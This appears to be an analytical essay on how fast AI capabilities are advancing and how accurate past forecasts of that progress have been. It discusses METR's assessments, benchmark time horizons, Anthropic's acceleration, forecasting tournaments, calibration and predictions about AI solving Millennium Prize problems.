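METR had found much weaker evidence in August. In 2026, AI had helped solve three problems from five well-known lists. Submissions of papers in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, had roughly doubled between January and July, but the number of papers is weak evidence of their value. djbinder's count includes several months that METR could not have covered.

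METR also found no clear acceleration in progress on making algorithms more efficient. The chess program Stockfish has steadily gained about 50 Elo points a year from better software since 2013. In a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI was credited with five contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. METR found this puzzling, because a simple method using AI had recently set records on all five optimisation problems its creators tried. METR suggests that people may spend less on AI in these fields, that the problems may suit models less well, or that companies may keep their discoveries secret. Whatever the reason, a jump in one field is a poor basis for expecting one in another.

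### Benchmarks and work inside companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the best-known charts exaggerate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving. He estimated models' benchmark horizons from their ECI scores and compared them with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. For the same models, at 80 per cent success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

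Naam also estimates that the best models had an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. But these ratios compare different models, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer measures of how much harder real work is.

METR's own research supports part of this criticism. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most jobs, and agents do worse when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically. According to METR's *Notes*, its researchers found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

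Some of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and an employee who knows the code may need much less time. If an employee works five times as fast as a newcomer, a task that METR rates at two hours takes the employee 24 minutes. A model that can only just complete this task has a horizon of two hours by METR's measure and 24 minutes by the company's.

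Naam's post also responds to three objections: that the ECI may be the wrong basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some workplace tasks are impossible. Impossible tasks can greatly shorten a model's measured horizon. In the earlier example, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeded on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks. If 15 per cent of requests can't be fulfilled by anyone, perhaps because a necessary file is missing, the model has to succeed on 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Its 80 per cent horizon then falls from 30 minutes to seven and a half. If a fifth of requests are impossible, it has no 80 per cent horizon. The published ratios could therefore exaggerate the models' weakness by a large factor, but nobody outside the companies can say how large without knowing how many tasks were possible.

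If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, it would delay the effects of progress by about a year and a half at the fast rate or almost three years at the slow one, without slowing progress itself. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If this continued, the benchmark trend would become a poor guide to when AI can do long projects at work. But the data cover only four months at one company, and employees may have given better models messier work, which would hold the measured horizon down.

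### Anthropic's faster progress

Anthropic has published less data of this kind, but it let METR examine its internal records. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, compute and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

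The published evidence is mostly Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes models the company has not released. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

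METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but readers can't check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

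Outsiders have proposed other explanations for the published scores, including a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same rate of progress before and after. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that this fits the public models but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if progress afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before. Part of the apparent doubling of speed could then be a one-time gain.

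nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration is the effect of large-scale RL for reasoning, arriving a year late. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's didn't. Anthropic's own change of speed came in late 2025 and was about the same size. If AI assistance had caused it on top of the gain from reasoning, one might expect the leading models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has sped up only once.

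This is a good reason to doubt the 80 per cent figure. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began, and its estimate is about what sustains the faster pace now. Later data could help distinguish the explanations. If reasoning RL caused the change, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at the new rate, or rise more slowly as the gains from RL run out. If AI assistance caused it, the scores should rise even faster as the models improve, and other companies with similar models should also see a second acceleration.

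### When AI speeds up AI research

Extrapolation assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep growing in the same way. For most of the past decade, developers got better models by adding chips and researchers at fairly steady rates. Once models do a large share of the research, each improvement changes how quickly the next one comes.

In a hypothetical example, the first step of AI progress takes 12 months, and each step makes research 50 per cent faster. If every step requires the same amount of research, the next three take 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months. The four steps take 29 months, while someone extrapolating from the first would expect 48. But new ideas also get harder to find. If every step requires 50 per cent more research than the last, each still takes 12 months. Progress accelerates only if research speeds up by more than the amount required grows, and a trend from before AI did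 much research can't show whether it will.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement with the same compute takes nine times the labour.

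Cotra's range for this is four to nine times, and she raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. This agreement is weak support for her estimate, since people are poor judges of their own productivity and the weights in the model are assumptions. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR instead used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

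Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three links: how much research labour better models supply, how much that labour adds to total research effort when compute is fixed, and how much that effort improves the models. He thinks the evidence from Anthropic greatly strengthens the case for the first link. For the second link, the doubled pace is evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would already have prevented any large gain, but the shortage could still start to matter later. METR reported no foreseeable bottlenecks, although Anthropic removed the supporting analysis.

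One year of faster progress is not enough to show whether the trend has become a steeper line or an upward curve. Anthropic's index has recently been rising by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. A steeper line would add another 29 points over the next year, while a second doubling of the pace would add 58. The gap between those forecasts equals almost two years of progress at the old rate.

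## How accurate forecasts of AI capability have been

Since 2021 several groups have collected dated, numerical predictions about AI and checked them against what happened. Most were too low, but some well-known ones were too high.

### Competition mathematics, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, which his research group had created. The best score on it was then 6.9 per cent.

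Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results. Forecasters had predicted a score of 12.7 per cent on the MATH benchmark for June 2022. The actual score was 50.3 per cent, a level they had not expected until 2025. On the MMLU benchmark they predicted 57 per cent, and the result was 68 per cent. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was also a little faster than predicted on a video benchmark, but a little slower on recognising images altered to cause errors.

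Hypermind's software limited how uncertain a forecast could be, which may have made the misses look worse. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record whose software had no such limit. The score reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

The record score came from a model called Minerva, whose developers published the result on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high, because the best score was still about 7 per cent. A forecaster needs a very wide range when one new model can raise a score by more than 40 points.

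Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score, 69.6 per cent, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were well within the range he expected. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he judged from only these two benchmarks that the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus had done about as well as he had, and that Hypermind had done worst.

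### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the correct answer on the four AI questions.

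| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, so a general distrust of new technology can't explain these numbers. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

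### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 20 per cent likely happen about 20 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose three people each forecast the same ten events, of which five happen:

- Ana gives every event 50 per cent.
- Ben gives 80 per cent to five events, of which four happen, and 20 per cent to the other five, of which one happens.
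- Cleo agrees with Ben about which events are likely, but says 90 and 10 per cent.

Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ben's forecasts are more useful because they separate likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score, here the average squared gap between the forecast and an outcome of 1 or 0, rewards both calibration and this separation, and lower scores are better. Ana scores 0.25, Ben 0.16 and Cleo 0.17, and Cleo scores worse than Ben only because she is overconfident.

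The superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes in the tournament an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and all four happened. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of this on their figures would be about 1 in 32,000. But better language models caused all four, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If the outcomes were completely dependent on one another, the chance could be as high as 2.3 per cent, the lowest of the four probabilities. On the specialists' figures, it could be as high as 8.6 per cent. The result is still strong evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI, but much weaker than it would be if the outcomes were independent.

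In January 2026, Cotra gave five tasks an 80 per cent chance of being achievable by AI by the end of the year, and five harder ones a 20 per cent chance. If her forecasts were well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the first five and one of the others. She scored them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence. AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks: playing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad. It could probably also make a simple visual novel, but the tasks involving a short video and a child's birthday party remained doubtful.

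Writing a publishable mathematics paper was the only one of the harder tasks that seemed within reach, and some people doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to do it. No AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. These results are consistent with good calibration, but Cotra thinks the milestones are arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she predicted.

Forecasts without probabilities can't be checked for calibration. The State of AI Report, which publishes about ten predictions a year, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. Its 48 per cent hit rate would be excellent for predictions that most people thought unlikely and poor for safe ones.

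### Todd's scoring of 18 months

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that specialists had underestimated it somewhat less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. When company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

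In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd published an article arguing that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He later checked the article's figures for what a continued trend would bring by the end of 2026, and counted about three as on track and three or four as too low. He had also made formal forecasts since August 2025 as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. He compared his median and range for these, and the other panellists' medians, with the latest results. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the experts' forecast for 2030.

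| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, 2030 | Median expert: 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most panellists: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most panellists: 4% | 5.7% |
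| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd judges that three of his forecasts fell within his range and two were much too low. He and most of the panel also correctly expected AI to have had little effect on employment and GDP by now.

The timing of Todd's review favours his conclusion. Most of these quantities only rise, so a result in July can show that a forecast for December was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until December. Suppose that five of ten year-end forecasts will prove too low and five too high. In October, a reviewer may already be able to mark several of the low forecasts as wrong, but would have to leave all the others open. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may well be too high, but it doesn't yet count as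 a miss.

The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasts appear. Panel organisers prefer benchmarks with low current scores, since a benchmark that models have nearly mastered can show little further progress. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon also all use tasks that a computer can check, the kind on which models have improved fastest. A panel that asked mainly about events such as weddings and birthday parties would have produced different results. Still, question selection can't explain away the FrontierMath result, which passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than three years early.

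### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described overestimating AI progress. He had thought that much larger RL runs might produce a jump to an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons had been doubling faster that year than before, about every 135 days, but had not jumped. Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 to 15 per cent, and predicted a doubling time of around 170 days for the next two years.

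Greenblatt's correction may have been too large. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-5's horizon is about three and a half hours, and a 170-day doubling time would have raised the best horizon to about seven and a half hours by February 2026. METR estimates 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, although the range around that estimate includes Greenblatt's figure. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote that he had expected progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025 but now expected it to be faster.

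The best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI automates programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They graded its predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted.

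In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual score reached only 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's value and the effect of AI on the speed of research were also below the predictions, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly above, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The overall figure is an average over categories. Giving each prediction equal weight raises it to 75 per cent, because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which had grown mostly as expected.

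*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put progress by August 2026 at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. Part of the improvement may come from a change in the questions, since the update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss. It also listed new failures: China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and the leading companies' security was weaker. Revenue, however, had overtaken the scenario. According to Todd, *AI 2027* had the largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

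A scenario can also differ from its authors' best guess. Lifland's median date for an AI that could outperform the best programmers was 2030, well after the date in the scenario. Like Greenblatt, the authors lengthened their timelines during 2025 after a year without a jump, then shortened them again within months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that makes human programmers dispensable from late 2029 to mid-2028. These reversals suggest that a few months of results are a poor reason to revise a forecast that reaches years ahead.

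### Trends, inputs and judgement

Simple extrapolation has a good record overall. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants were no more accurate than a formula that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than the trend formula. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow changes, which such formulas predict well. On MATH, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate.

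For AI, the best evidence comes from a survey of 421 people who forecast, about a year ahead, the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results. The survey's benchmarks included RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems), Cybench (hacking competitions), and OSWorld (everyday computer tasks).

| Benchmark | Score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast | Result |
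|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Epoch AI attributes the large miss on Cybench partly to forecasters who judged by how hard the test seemed instead of extending the trend. Most respondents were fairly junior and expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2040. Those who expected this by 2030 were about as accurate as the rest. Despite their high expectations for AI, respondents greatly underestimated revenue, predicting a combined $16 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when the result was $30.4 billion. Cotra, who came third, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic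 about revenue.

It is hard to decide which trend to extrapolate. Just before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the best FrontierMath score was 2 per cent, and just after it was 24 per cent. At the end of 2025, a forecaster could have assumed that the odds of solving a problem would keep growing at the past year's rate. With that growth measured from 24 per cent, the forecast for September 2026 would be about 55 per cent, while measured from 2 per cent it would be about 91, close to the actual 94. Todd says he made a similar mistake in early 2025, when he often chose a figure halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer, faster one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20.

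Other forecasters model the inputs to progress. The growth in chip supply since Epoch AI made its estimate for 2030 shows that these inputs have been fairly predictable. The AI Futures Project says most of its uncertainty about dates comes from not knowing how much capability a given amount of compute will produce.

Steinhardt's forecast for 2023 is a small test of this approach, because he wrote down how much he expected each source of improvement to add to the MATH score. The total was about right, but some of the individual estimates were wrong, and their errors partly cancelled out. He forgot that larger models would also train on more text, and he expected the record-setting model to have more specialised mathematical training than Minerva, when it had less.

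Small changes in the assumptions can also shift a modelled date by a lot. In a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, Kokotajlo assumes that AI makes programmers twice as fast, that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months, and that AI can replace programmers once it makes them 20 times as fast. The speedup minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. With a doubling time of three and a half months, an estimate derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would take 15 months. The model has not yet been tested against outcomes.

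Expert judgement has no such explicit assumptions to check, and experts disagree widely. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so relying on a single expert is risky. Experts forecast AI progress better than superforecasters did in 2022, but they don't always expect faster progress. In June 2026 the median superforecaster expected models to reach 80 per cent success on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

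### Averages and particular abilities

Averages were again somewhat easier to forecast than single tests, because some of the errors cancelled out. On the four percentage scores in the 2025 survey, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average. The average of the four forecasts was 62.5 per cent and the average result was 69, a miss of 6.5 points. Averaging does not help when every forecast is wrong in the same direction, as all four were in the 2022 tournament.

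There is little direct evidence of how accurately people can forecast indices such as the ECI, which did not exist when these forecasters made their predictions. Forecast errors vary much more for particular abilities. Cotra found mathematics well ahead of her forecasts and game-playing a bit ahead, while logistics and video were roughly on track. Even if she had forecast average progress correctly, she could not have known from that which abilities would jump.

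### Who foresaw the mathematics of 2026

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. Only one had been solved by 2025. OpenAI published a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of a third, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

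Few forecasters had expected anything like this. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which collected forecasts in August and September 2025, the median expert put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, at 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. Todd's own figure was 7 per cent by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, and many of the panel's sceptics made the same argument.

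In January 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2033. By mid-2026 it had moved later, to December 2035, even though models had won Olympiad gold in between. The question had only 17 forecasters, and it requires that an AI solve the problem independently and that the proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

Such conditions make these forecasts hard to score. LEAP's question requires the Clay Institute to accept the solution, which it does only after at least two years have passed since publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, therefore gave only 2 per cent for 2027 but 40 per cent for 2030. His 2027 forecast will probably score very well, even though the mathematics was done in 2026. Mathematicians can check a result much faster than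 the prize rules allow for. In July 2026, an AI model resolved a problem from 1939, and others had verified the result by the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*).

A forecast can also score well because the question was about the wrong company. In December 2025, traders in a small prediction market, *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, put the chance at 5 per cent. Since the proof came from Anthropic, those who bet against OpenAI should win. Traders in a broader market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, put the chance of no accepted proof at 86 per cent, of a proof by AI alone at 3 per cent, and of one by people and AI together at 8 per cent.

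The most accurate forecasts came from people in the industry. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and might need a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. He was right about the problem and his forecast was only a few months early, though a competitor published the solution. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, with a correct prediction in July 2025 that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

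Mayland said his forecast depended most on how seriously he took Hassabis. Hassabis knew about unpublished work, which most panellists could not see, but company leaders also have commercial reasons to sound optimistic. Their success here is a reason to give more weight to their specific claims about work in progress. It is weaker support for their broader predictions of human-level AI, most of which are for dates still in the future.
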